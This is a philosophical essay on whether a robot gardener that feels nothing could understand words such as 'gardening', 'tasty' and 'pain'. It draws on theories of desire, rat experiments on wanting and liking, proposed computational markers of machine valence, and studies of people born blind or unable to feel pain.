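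Philosophers and linguists call the suggestion about lobster rolls the acquaintance inference. It disappears if the speaker says that the rolls "must be" tasty, perhaps because she has seen the queue. It can also disappear when she is describing how something tastes to someone else, as when she says that the new cat food is tasty because the cat has finished it.

Unlike *tasty*, the word *gardening* doesn't suggest that the speaker has tried the thing it describes. "My neighbour is gardening, though I've never touched a spade" is an ordinary remark. "Gardening is fun" does suggest that the speaker has tried it, but the suggestion comes from "fun", which *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste* (2020) lists alongside "delicious" and "frightening" as a word of this type. A doctor who has never gardened could say "Gardening is good for the knees".

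This result is weaker evidence against Anderson than it might seem, because a word's meaning can include a feeling without producing the acquaintance inference. "She savoured the oysters, though I've never eaten one" is also an ordinary remark, even though savouring requires pleasure. The inference appears when speakers give their own verdict on something, and calling an activity gardening or savouring isn't a verdict.

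The inference also concerns what people may say rather than what they can understand. A person who has never eaten lobster can't properly say that the lobster rolls are tasty, but she understands a friend who tells her so. In 2014, Ninan explained this by proposing that speakers should say only what they know, and that people normally learn whether food is tasty by tasting it. On that account, the need for experience isn't part of what "tasty" means. *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste* raises difficulties for this explanation. Ninan later defended a different one in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*. It also relies on an account of assertion, and he presents it as compatible with several rival theories of truth and content.

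So even "tasty", which is obviously linked to experience, doesn't give Anderson a simple example of a word whose meaning includes experience. The robot still can't properly say some things. If a child asks whether gardening is fun, it should answer that most people seem to think so.

### Pleasant words

In the 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood tried to measure meaning with a method he called the semantic differential. He asked people to rate words on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Three dimensions, which he called evaluation, potency and activity, accounted for much of the variation in their answers. Evaluation, roughly how good or bad the word seemed, accounted for the largest share. In 2013 Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published average pleasantness ratings for nearly fourteen thousand English words.

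People can evidently rate almost any word as pleasant or unpleasant, whether or not it names a feeling. But a high rating for "gardening" would be more simply explained by many people liking gardens, so such ratings may not support Anderson's suspicion that feelings run all through the vocabulary.

A word can become less pleasant without changing its meaning. Most people find "sunshine" pleasant, for example. If a long drought made everyone dread clear skies, they would rate the word lower, but it would still mean light from the sun, and forecasters could use it as before. Sunshine also has no motive, so whatever makes the word pleasant can't be the kind of feeling Anderson had in mind.

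Ratings can even be at odds with the motive for an activity. People have root canal treatment because they want to be free of pain, yet few would rate the phrase as pleasant. So ratings seem to measure how people feel when they think of the activity, which mixes the motive with feelings about the drilling, the bill and their last visit.

Two otherwise unrelated words can also have the same ratings. "Grandmother" and "soup", for example, might be rated quite similarly. Osgood's scales capture something real about words, which matters to a novelist choosing between "garden" and "plot". But this is emotional colouring or association, and a machine can learn to predict much of it from text.

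### Counting verbs

Anderson thought that his suggestion might cover a significant percentage of English terms. Two lists, with forty-two verbs in all, give a rough idea of how many action words it could cover, and the linguists who used them weren't thinking about feelings. In Bromhead and Ye's collection, Goddard names eighteen verbs of physical activity that are more common than "climb". Ten, such as "walk", "sit" and "carry", are for moving, keeping still or handling things. The other eight are "eat", "drink", "cook", "play", "fight", "sing", "laugh" and "cry". Levin and Rappaport Hovav reproduce a list of twenty-four verbs for things people can do to a book, such as "abridge", "annotate", "appreciate", "footnote" and "pirate".

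Very few of these verbs apply only when the subject feels something. "Appreciate" probably does, and "play" may in the sense that applies to children. "Laugh" and "cry" do not, because an actor can laugh without being amused and an onion can make someone cry who isn't sad. That makes one or two verbs out of forty-two, or four if "laugh" and "cry" are counted anyway.

More of them typically involve a feeling. Besides those four, "eat", "drink", "sing", "fight" and perhaps "cook" bring some pleasure, hunger or anger to mind, and so do "castigate" and "excoriate", which are on the list of things to do to a book. That makes eleven, or about a quarter of the total. "Gardening" would belong in this group if it belongs in any.

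Only a few more verbs carry emotional colouring. Someone who says that an editor bowdlerised a book, or that a website pirated it, is expressing disapproval. The editor may have been pleased with the result, so these verbs don't reveal the motives of the people they describe.

Counting general knowledge would bring in all forty-two, since people know that sitting down can be a relief and some know that cataloguing can be satisfying. But people also know that dropping a rock on one's foot hurts, so general knowledge would also bring in "rock", which Anderson didn't want on his list.

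These counts are rough, and common verbs may give too low a figure because English has many rarer ones that suggest a mood, such as "trudge" and "saunter" for walking. Still, if a quarter is about right for typical cases, that would be a significant percentage. Anderson could claim that quarter only if typical cases are part of meaning and the robot can't grasp the feelings in them.

He could claim far more if wanting something always depended on feeling, because almost every verb for a deliberate action involves somebody wanting something. "Weeding", "making dinner" and "murder" would then all depend on feeling.

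## Is the motive a feeling or a functional state?

A woman who wants roses in July plants them in April, looks forward to them and feels pleased when they open. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. If wanting roses only means being disposed to bring them about, the robot gardener wants roses too. A wish for roses could then be part of what "gardening" means, and the robot could still understand the word. Anderson's weaker claim holds only if the wish is something the woman feels.

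### Three accounts of desire

The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a desire is a disposition to act. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some. She may also feel good about tea and keep thinking of it, but these are only effects of the desire. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes a similar account, in which a desire is a state that works with a person's beliefs to produce action. This defines desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". On either account, what Anderson calls a functional desire is a desire, and Frp really does want blossoms in July.

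Some desires seem to have little to do with acting. In 1994 the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that grow rooted to the ground and have no disposition even to try to move. They watch the sky, hope for sun and are delighted when it comes out. If they want sunshine, as they seem to, wanting may be a tendency to feel pleased or attracted. On that theory, the robot gardener wants nothing. It pulls up groundsel without wanting it gone, so even "weeding" would depend on feeling.

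Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that desires give people reasons to act only insofar as they are dispositions to have feelings such as attraction and aversion. Robinson's interlocutor said something similar about the chops. On Smithies and Weiss's view, Frp's functional desire would make it plant roses but give it no reason to. This supports the idea that Frp's gardening has no point for Frp. It gives less support to the claim about meaning, since people call something gardening without first deciding whether the gardener has a reason for it.

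The American philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a third account in 2004. He held that to want something is to treat it as a reward, so that getting it drives a certain kind of learning, and that action and pleasure are normal effects of doing so. Whether the robot wants roses would then depend on whether its builders made it learn in this way. A robot that changes how it prunes when more roses follow would want roses even if it felt nothing, while one with a fixed instruction to plant in April would not, however carefully it checked the forecast.

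Anderson's argument needs desires to be felt, which only the pleasure theory guarantees, and he doesn't argue for that theory. When he describes Aval, his conscious creature that never feels good or bad, he puts its "desires" in quotation marks and calls them functional dispositions. This distinguishes felt from unfelt desires, but it doesn't show which kind people mean when they talk about gardeners.

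### Wanting without liking

Rats stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge used these faces to measure how much rats liked a taste, separately from how hard they worked to get it. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats made the same faces as healthy ones. Two years later Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, though their faces showed no more liking for the food and, if anything, more disgust.

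Barlassina discusses a similar case in *Valence*. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala still look as if they enjoy salt, but they refuse any solution with more than 0.2 per cent of it.

Anderson wrote of feelings that "ultimately" motivate behaviour, so he could reply that wanting depends on earlier liking, and that a rat works for sugar because sugar once tasted good. An experiment from 2013 makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Berridge and a colleague taught rats that a squirt of horribly salty water would follow whenever a certain lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats an appetite for salt, which they had never had before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats hurried over and nibbled it. The salty water had always tasted nasty to them, so remembered pleasure could not have drawn them to the lever.

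Berridge writes "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he doesn't assume that either is conscious. A rat's facial expression doesn't prove that it feels pleasure, and a rat rushing to a lever may feel some urge that no one has measured. Berridge and two colleagues also showed thirsty volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no change in how they felt.

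Planning a border is very different from drinking more squash on impulse. When the woman with the beans chooses between roses and dahlias, she may well imagine each in flower and notice which pleases her more. Carruthers's *On Valence* describes a growing view that pleasantness and unpleasantness are the common scale for all intuitive decisions, in animals as well as people. Barlassina disagrees. He thinks most motivation to change things in the world is independent of how anything feels, such as the commands that move his fingers as he types. He adds that some hunger feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant but still makes people look for food. If he is right, much of the motivation for weeding is also independent of how anything feels.

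The experiments show that a motive can produce action without pleasure, though not that human gardeners' motives usually do. They support Wierzbicka and Goddard's decision to list "want" and "feel" as separate words. They also mean that Anderson needs a further reason to think that the motive in "gardening" is felt.

### If pleasure is a job that a state does

Anderson allows that Frp's control system could have every functional property of a human gardener's desires. If feeling good is just having a state that does a certain job, then a machine with a state that does the whole job feels good, and nothing could be quite like Frp as Anderson describes it. If feeling good is something more, it is hard to see how the extra part could have entered the meaning of a word that people learn from one another.

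Several researchers have tried to describe the function of valenced experiences, which are experiences that feel good or bad. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin suggests that such an experience picks out something present or imagined, such as the taste of ice cream or a stone in one's shoe. It then motivates an action that amounts to judging the thing good or bad, such as continuing to eat or taking off the shoe, probably by feeding into further thought rather than triggering the action directly. On this account, feeling motivated to do something doesn't count as a valenced experience, although imagining the result may produce one.

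Butlin's views on existing programs suggest two ways to build the robot gardener. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, has a network that rates possible future positions. These ratings affect which moves the program makes, so they are candidates for valence. A deep Q-network goes straight from the screen image to a score for each available action. Butlin thinks these scores are more like feelings of motivation, since they come at the end of the evaluation. One robot gardener could picture July with and without roses, rate the two pictures and plant accordingly. Another could take in the date, the soil and the forecast and produce a score for planting. Only the first would be a candidate for anything like looking forward to July, even if their gardens looked the same.

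Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects thirteen proposed conditions from earlier work. One is choosing actions by how desirable their expected results are, which Frp does when it considers the flood. Another requires a "liking" component that sets values and a separate "wanting" component that adjusts behaviour. Campero also notes that unpleasant experiences make creatures try to end the experience itself. A gardener who takes a painkiller for her bad back and goes on digging relieves the pain without treating her back. Injured fish prefer places where a local anaesthetic is available. A robot with a worn joint would be doing something more like this if it gave up some of its battery to silence the warning signal than if it stopped to repair the joint. Campero's sources disagree about whether such conditions are necessary,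 sufficient or just typical, so meeting most of the thirteen wouldn't settle whether a robot feels anything.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues make the boldest claim in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), which is that there must be something it is like to be a system such as their artificial agent. The agent lives in a simple simulated world and has three needs that it must meet to "survive". It can't observe its own simulated body directly, so it has to infer from limited signals which need is most pressing and how confident it should be in its plan, and it changes course as that confidence rises and falls. Solms and colleagues think that these changes in confidence are the physical form of feeling. They argue that things are good or bad for the agent itself, that its needs differ in kind (a creature can't make up for suffocating by cooling down), and that only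 the most urgent need gets its full attention. If they are right, a robot gardener with a battery to charge, joints to keep dry and a motor that overheats might have feelings whether or not its builders intended it.

The researchers predict that their agent will keep returning to a place where signals once meant that a need would be met, even after the signals stop meaning this, as zebrafish return to a place where they have had cocaine. They don't report having run the test, and they say that passing it wouldn't be decisive, since a faulty sensor could produce the same behaviour. They care about the mechanism, but their argument from it doesn't show that having the right mechanism makes a system conscious. They point out that swapping one person's red for another's green would change nothing, while swapping pleasure for pain would lead to disastrous choices. But they concede that this only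 limits what a feeling can be like if the state is already conscious.

A defender of Anderson can use that gap. Butlin lists being conscious as a separate condition. Barlassina's view that an experience feels pleasant because it carries the command "More of me!" explains what turns a neutral experience into a pleasant one. Neither account implies that a machine with no experiences would come to feel pleasure by running the right commands. Functionalists will ask why consciousness should be the exception. The philosopher William Lycan argues in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that anyone who thinks machines in particular can't feel needs an objection that doesn't apply equally to human beings made of matter. It isn't enough that we can easily picture Frp feeling nothing. Frankish (2022) reports experiments by Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma in which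 people were more likely to call an unfeeling copy of a human being conceivable if the question said "zombie" rather than "duplicate", and the word "robot" may have a similar effect.

The defender could more safely withdraw what Anderson allowed. His weaker claim requires only that the robot sort cases of gardening as well as a person does, not that it share the inner workings of a gardener's desires. The robot that goes straight from forecast to score would meet that requirement, and it could lack pleasure even if pleasure is nothing more than a state's functional role. It could also lack the phenomenal concept of pleasure. David Papineau holds that pain is a physical property but that people have two different ways of thinking about such properties, one of them phenomenal. If only creatures that have been in the state can think of it in that way, the robot is still missing something. The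 drawback of this reply is that the missing thing is now a piece of machinery, which an engineer could in principle install.

### If a feeling is more than its job

Now suppose that no functional role guarantees a feeling. Imagine an allotment society in which half the members have never felt anything, though nobody knows this, including them. Their inner states do everything that feelings do in the others. They fuss over their leeks, complain about slugs and say they wouldn't miss a Sunday. Children on the neighbouring plots learn the word "gardening" from both halves and find no difference. It would be very odd if half the people who taught them the word didn't understand it.

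A defender could answer that people already apply some words based on more than what a creature does. The best-known evidence is Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009). Participants read about either a student called Timmy or a simple robot called Jimmy, which had a camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story, Timmy or Jimmy picked out a red box and moved it as instructed. In the other, the box gave him an electric shock and he didn't try to move it again. Participants then rated whether he had seen red, or felt pain, from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes). The analysis included 372 people with some philosophical training and 231 without.

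| Average answer | Timmy saw red | Jimmy saw red | Timmy felt pain | Jimmy felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With philosophical training | 5.90 | 3.48 | 6.44 | 2.02 |
| Without philosophical training | 5.98 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 2.54 |

People without training were willing to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain, though it had reacted to the shock just as Timmy had. Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people care whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In later experiments, participants tended to deny that the robot felt anger (3.06) and were undecided about whether it smelled bananas (4.11) or vomit (4.15). They were more willing to say that it smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31), the chemical that gives bananas their smell, but whose name would mean nothing good or bad to most of them.

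That pattern would support Anderson, because it would mean that ordinary speakers treat pleasant and unpleasant states as a special group and don't attribute them to machines. But other experimenters found that people's answers about a robot's smells and emotions did not vary with pleasantness and depended more on what the robot was for. Sytsma himself has given up the explanation based on pleasantness. According to Wyrwa's *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022), he now thinks people regard colours as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to bodies, so they think a robot can see colours but can't feel pain because it has no flesh.

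Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said Jimmy "saw red" only because they had no other way to say that he had detected the colour. When they let participants also choose "detected", "located" or "identified", only 28 per cent said that Jimmy saw green, compared with 57 per cent for Timmy, an ordinary student. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma replied that something must have gone wrong with the question, since only half would say that even Timmy had detected green. With a similar list, he found that 42 per cent said Jimmy saw blue. When he reworded the options so that each mentioned a box, slightly more than half did.

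The basic difference between red and pain has held up better than its explanation. A large project to replicate philosophy experiments reproduced it. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the study across cultures and found the difference again when they asked whether the robot was "experiencing" red or pain. Wyrwa objects that two or three kinds of state are too few to reveal how people think about consciousness in general, since seeing red and feeling pain differ in many other ways. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that ordinary people have no concept of consciousness, but Anderson needs only the narrower finding that people withhold a word from a machine that behaves appropriately.

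But even "pain" may not be as closely tied to feeling as he needs. In *Pain Judgments and T-Tests*, Sytsma describes studies with Kevin Reuter in which many people accepted that there can be pains nobody feels. On this view, an injured soldier who notices nothing during battle may still have a pain in his leg. Also, the questions about Jimmy concerned colours, smells, pain and anger, so the answers don't show whether people would say that he gardens.

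A better reply to the allotment case is that words can depend on something speakers can't detect, as "water" seems to in the Twin Earth example. In the same way, "enjoy" might stand for the felt state that most speakers have, even if they could never tell it from a perfect imitation. If the members of the allotment society discovered the truth, they might well say that half of them had never really enjoyed anything. This seems right, and it answers the dilemma for "enjoy". But they would surely say that those members had still gardened for years, just without enjoying it, as people already say of the woman who gardens for wages.

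### Motives that cause nothing

Robinson holds that feelings are real but cause nothing, a view called epiphenomenalism. Anderson explains how this fits with Robinson's functionalism about meaning. If only the functional properties of beliefs and desires help explain what people do, it is reasonable to think that only those properties give beliefs and desires their content.

The view that feelings have no effects is hard to reconcile with Anderson's suggestion about felt motives, which he presents as a reading of Robinson. Feelings without effects can't motivate anyone. On this view, a state of the neighbour's brain both sends her out with the trowel and produces her pleasure, but the pleasure doesn't cause her to garden. So if a motive is part of the meaning of "gardening", it must be a functional state, which a robot can have.

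One way out is to separate what causes the neighbour to plant from what she is planting for. Her pleasure in July comes too late to cause her planting in April, but it can still be the purpose of that planting. Robinson's interlocutor spoke of the "ultimate purposes" of action, and something can be a purpose without being a cause. An epiphenomenalist could therefore accept that a flood in May would take away the point of the planting. Anderson would need to reword his suggestion so that "gardening" draws on the feelings that give gardening its point, not on feelings that motivate it.

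He could also reject epiphenomenalism, as Solms and colleagues do. They think an animal in a burning building struggles for air because it feels itself suffocating. Anderson can agree and still hold that Frp would behave in the same way without feeling. Something unfelt might produce in Frp the behaviour that pleasure produces in the neighbour, just as a battery can turn a clock's hands in place of a spring.

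Robinson can't take that way out, and his view raises a further question about language. If feelings have no effects, no feeling has ever led anybody to say or write anything, and English would have developed in exactly the same way among people who felt nothing. It is then hard to see how either "gardening" or "pain" could have drawn any of its meaning from feelings. Yet Robinson holds that a robot which has never been in pain doesn't fully understand the word "pain", so he must think that a word can owe some of its meaning to a feeling that never influenced how anyone used it. He therefore can't rule this out for "gardening" just because feelings cause nothing. He would need more ordinary evidence, such as the fact that people can garden for years and hate it.

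## Do people who lack a feeling understand the words for it?

Robinson says that a robot that has never felt pain doesn't fully understand "pain". A few people have never felt pain either, or not in the usual way, and psychologists have asked them about it. If the Phenomenal Concept Requirement is right, these people should be missing part of the word's meaning.

### Watching other people get hurt

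People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, feel no pain when they injure themselves. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but they can't sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. Young children with the condition may bite their own mouths and fingers until they wound them.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared twelve people who have congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the patients did not show discomfort, grimace or pull away when their limbs and faces were exposed to prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, pinching, and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

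Both groups then did three tasks. In the first, they read or heard descriptions of situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated the pain from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for other people. In the second, they judged pain from people's facial expressions. In the third, they rated the victim's pain, again from 1 to 10, in clips of accidents such as a skateboarder landing on his back, a boxer badly twisting an ankle, and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips didn't include the victims' faces or cries.

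The patients' ratings of other people's pain in the described situations did not differ from the control group's, and the patients read pain in faces about equally well. But they gave the filmed accidents lower and more varied ratings, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

The first result shows that someone can know a lot about what "pain" means without having felt any. A patient who rates dental drilling well above a mosquito bite can follow most of what people say about pain and answer sensibly. But she may have learned this from other people, who often talk about dentists. Robinson's C3PO could presumably learn as much the same way.

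Nobody had told the patients about the woman on the treadmill, so they had to judge a new case for themselves. They knew the word "pain" and could apply it as well as anyone when they could see a face. When they couldn't, their own lack of pain seems to have made them less reliable at estimating how much an accident hurts.

The patients differ somewhat from Anderson's robot, which sorts every case correctly and still misses part of the meaning. The patients' sorting was affected by the experience they lacked. A robot that rated the clips as well as most people do would have done better than the patients, and it would be strange to tell the patients that they don't know what "pain" means.

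Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents. The control group showed no such link. Danziger and two other colleagues followed up with brain scans in 2009. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, higher empathy scores went with more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective, again only among the patients. The patients may have been working out what the control group could tell from their own experience.

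### "Weird in a bad way"

These studies test the Requirement only if the patients have never felt pain, and specialists disagree about how to describe these patients. A review, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2019), calls the condition's name a misnomer because it confuses pain with nociception, the nervous system's detection of harm. The review proposes "congenital nociceptor deficiency" instead, which names the faulty nerve cells without specifying what the patients feel.

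Lorimer Moseley, who studies pain at the University of South Australia, has talked at length to a few people with congenital insensitivity to pain. In *What about congenital insensitivity to pain?*, an article for the International Association for the Study of Pain, he reports that they describe some feelings as "yuck" or "weird in a bad way". He would probably call these feelings pain if he had them, but they are hard to locate and rarely correspond to an injury. One man had a nagging feeling for several months before he learned that he had a benign tumour in the same place. The feeling did not return after surgeons removed the tumour. Moseley still agrees that people with the condition don't experience pain, and he suspects that they never learned how to.

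If "weird in a bad way" is a kind of pain, then the patients satisfy the Requirement, and their good performance is no evidence against it. If it isn't, they have still felt something close to pain. In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, the philosophers Frédérique de Vignemont and Pierre Jacob divide ordinary pain into two parts, one sensory and bodily, the other emotional. They think empathising with someone in pain involves imagining the emotional part, which differs from merely believing the person is in pain.

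On that account, the patients have what they need for empathy, because they know what it is to dislike a feeling and want it to stop, even if they may never have felt a sharp stab in a particular toe. *Pain suffering and the self* argues that such patients feel distress when they see pictures of injured bodies. The robot gardener could believe that the woman on the treadmill was in pain, but it couldn't imagine either part of the pain, because it has never disliked anything.

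In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how a man can understand menstrual pain. Most men presumably understand it by thinking of other pains, which is how understanding should work under the looser version of the Requirement.

### Words for seeing

Researchers have studied many more people who were born blind. John Locke thought that a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that blind children understand such words much better than this. They wrote that by the age of three, one child was using words for seeing in ways that seemed appropriate, "except we knew she was blind". A blind girl called Kelli knew that ideas don't have colours.

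In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults understood verbs for perceiving, such as "stare" and "peek", and verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glimmer". The two groups gave nearly identical judgments of how similar the verbs were in meaning.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) points out that the blind participants may have drawn on their other senses. The judgements depended mostly on how intense the light was, which separates "twinkle" from "blaze", and how steady it was, which separates "glow" from "flicker". Sounds can also be faint or intense, and steady or broken. Staring takes effort and attention, which a blind person knows from listening hard. Someone could therefore understand these verbs by remapping them, which means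 using one kind of experience in place of another.

Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, looked for direct evidence of remapping. They asked 25 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people to memorise lists of phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", some with their hands on a table and others with their hands behind their backs. Earlier work had found that keeping the hands behind the back makes phrases about manual actions harder to remember, perhaps because it interferes with imagining the movement. Since blind people explore objects with their hands, Dutriaux and Bottini expected this posture to make "see" phrases harder for the blind participants to remember too.

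Blind participants remembered "see" phrases better with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what Dutriaux and Bottini expected. The participants' odds of recalling the object were nearly twice as high in that posture. Posture had no reliable effect on the sighted group's memory for these phrases. Dutriaux and Bottini still think that blind people partly understand seeing in terms of movement. One of their explanations is that the blind participants took "to see a guitar" as something a sighted person does, and had to set aside their own way of exploring a guitar to understand it. This explanation is attractive, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

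### Colours and sharks

Remapping is much harder for colour, because nobody can hear or touch it. Colour is therefore a better test of whether people can understand a word without the relevant experience or a close substitute.

In the 1970s the researcher Marmor asked people which colours resembled each other. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* reports that people blind from early in life answered very similarly to the other participants. The blind participants said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for sighted people. Ostarek and Bottini describe later work in which some blind people's judgements produced the usual colour wheel. Blind participants also know that one lemon is likely to be the same colour as another, while cars come in any colour. When Bedny's team made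 up new kinds of object and asked about their colours, blind and sighted people gave the same answers, according to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*.

Blind people's knowledge of particular colours is patchier. In a study of animals by Kim and colleagues (2019), blind and sighted people largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but agreed least about colour (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024, *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*). Both groups judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. The blind participants were sometimes more accurate. According to Inverse, 55 per cent of them correctly said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted participants. The scales are too fine to see easily, and the blind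 participants may have inferred this from knowing that sharks are fish.

Blind people have less trouble with the colours of fruit and vegetables, perhaps because people mention, for example, that a green banana isn't ripe. In another study, most blind participants could name these colours accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting the fruit and vegetables into groups.

So a blind person may know that a strawberry is red without treating its redness as important. This comes closer to what Anderson needs than the errors about bears do, because it suggests that a person can know a fact about an experience without that fact playing the same part in her thinking as it does for people who have had the experience. But this is still a difference in how she uses the concept, and the robot gardener supposedly shows no such differences.

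Blind and sighted people show similar small differences in other tasks. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, eighteen blind and eighteen sighted people judged what an onlooker could tell about someone by looking. Both groups thought hair colour would be easier to make out than eye colour, but the blind group's judgements varied more, as did the ratings that people who feel no pain gave the filmed accidents. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge of everyday things but differed in the finer details, especially about animals.

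### The first words for sights and sounds

The gap is much larger in early childhood. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) matched 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who could say the same total number of words. It then looked at thirty words: ten visual words, including "see", "dark" and several colours, ten words for sounds and hearing, and ten abstract words, such as "pretend" and "tomorrow".

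After allowing for age, sighted children were 7.08 times more likely than blind children to say visual words, but the groups did not differ on words for sound or abstract words. Parents reported which words their children said, and some may have assumed that a blind child couldn't be saying "blue". Campbell and colleagues found that parents' reports generally agree well with other measures, so such assumptions probably don't explain the whole gap.

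The results for deaf children are harder to interpret. Hearing children were more likely than twenty deaf children with cochlear implants to say words about sound, words about sight and abstract words. The difference was no larger for words about sound than for words about sight, and it was largest for abstract words. The deaf children had little or no access to language before they received their implants, at between eight months and nearly three years old, so the lack of sound may matter less than the late start. Among deaf children learning American Sign Language, signs about sight were 6.39 times more likely than signs about sound, whether the children began learning at birth or later.

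Experience evidently helps children to learn a word, or gives them a reason to use it. Campbell and colleagues think that blind toddlers may put off words that are little use to them. But a child who learns a word without the experience may still understand it. Some blind children in the study were saying colour words at sixteen months. In earlier work, deaf signers could describe 95 per cent of the sounds that researchers played to them as vibrations.

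### Losing pleasure and failing to name it

None of these experiments tested whether someone who lacks a pleasure understands "gardening" or "making dinner". People with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure that often comes with depression, might seem the obvious participants.

Suppose the woman with the beans becomes depressed and no longer enjoys anything she grows. Whether or not she keeps gardening, she hasn't forgotten what gardening is, and she may be painfully aware of what she used to get out of it. Her case counts against any view on which understanding the word takes a present ability to enjoy things. She still meets the Requirement, which is only that a thinker has had the experience at some time.

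A better test would use someone who had never enjoyed anything. Researchers could adapt Danziger's tasks, asking this person to rate how much people enjoy various activities, first from descriptions and then from silent films of strangers digging. Anderson's suggestion would gain some support if the person had trouble with "gardening" and "making dinner" but not with "rock". Trouble with only "savour" and "enjoy" would favour Robinson's view.

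Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A man with alexithymia might come in from the garden in a good mood but be unable to say what sort of mood it was. The robot gardener is in the reverse position, since it can use the word for a feeling it has never had. If the man were poor at explaining words for emotions, that would show that having a feeling isn't enough to master the word for it, but not whether one can master the word without the feeling.

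### From one missing experience to none

Each group in the studies of pain and blindness lacks one kind of experience but has many others to reason from. The robot gardener has none, so these studies don't show whether it could understand the words.

Ostarek and Bottini describe people born without arms who understand and remember hand actions as well as anyone, though one study found that their short-term memory for such actions was worse. They have never grasped anything with a hand, but they have watched other people do it. Similarly, a person who has never felt pain may have felt boredom, fear or grief. Locke wrote of a blind man who concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. He was guessing, but he understood from hearing trumpets that scarlet must have a character of its own, whereas the robot has never experienced a sound.

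Anderson can therefore fall back on the looser version of the Requirement, which lets people build unfamiliar experiences from familiar ones. Every participant in these studies satisfies that version, so none of the results could have refuted it.

Robinson's side can point to colour, which blind people learn a great deal about even though their other experiences seem to help least there. Ostarek and Bottini review brain scans that support this reading. When judging how similar two colours were, sighted people used a part of the visual cortex that responds to colour, while blind people used regions associated with language. For verbs about light, like "sparkle", by contrast, *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found similar activity in blind and sighted people in a region that responds to verbs. Anceresi and colleagues found that 21 blind people recognised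 words faster when the words had many close neighbours in meaning, as measured from large collections of text, and that this effect was stronger in them than in sighted people. If blind people learn about colour mainly from language and inference, then other experiences, such as the sound of a trumpet, may contribute very little, and a robot has language and inference too.

I find this persuasive about what people need to make the judgements, but less persuasive about what they need to understand what they are judging, because blind people bring to those conversations about rubies a lifetime of experiencing how things sound, smell and feel. Scans can't separate what the conversations contribute from what that experience contributes. No experiment on human volunteers could remove the experience either, because somebody with no experiences at all would be unconscious.

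The strict version of the Requirement is harder to defend. People who have never felt ordinary pain can say what hurts and roughly how much, and people who have never seen red can say that it is closer to orange than to blue. Denying that they have a concept of pain or of red would mean using "concept" in a sense that leaves out most of what people use concepts for. If the Requirement is only a condition on full mastery, these people are a little short of full mastery. A feeling is at most one part of the meaning of "gardening", so someone without it might only have trouble guessing from a silent film how much a stranger is enjoying gardening.

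### When the answers match

Educators once used the term "verbalism" for blind people's talk of sights and colours, and some thought the words were empty. Campbell and colleagues reject that view as an ableist mistake. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* adds that nobody needs to have seen a dragon to understand the word "dragon". That is true, but it doesn't answer the Requirement, because we can imagine a dragon by combining lizards, wings and fire, while nobody can imagine red by combining things that have no colour.

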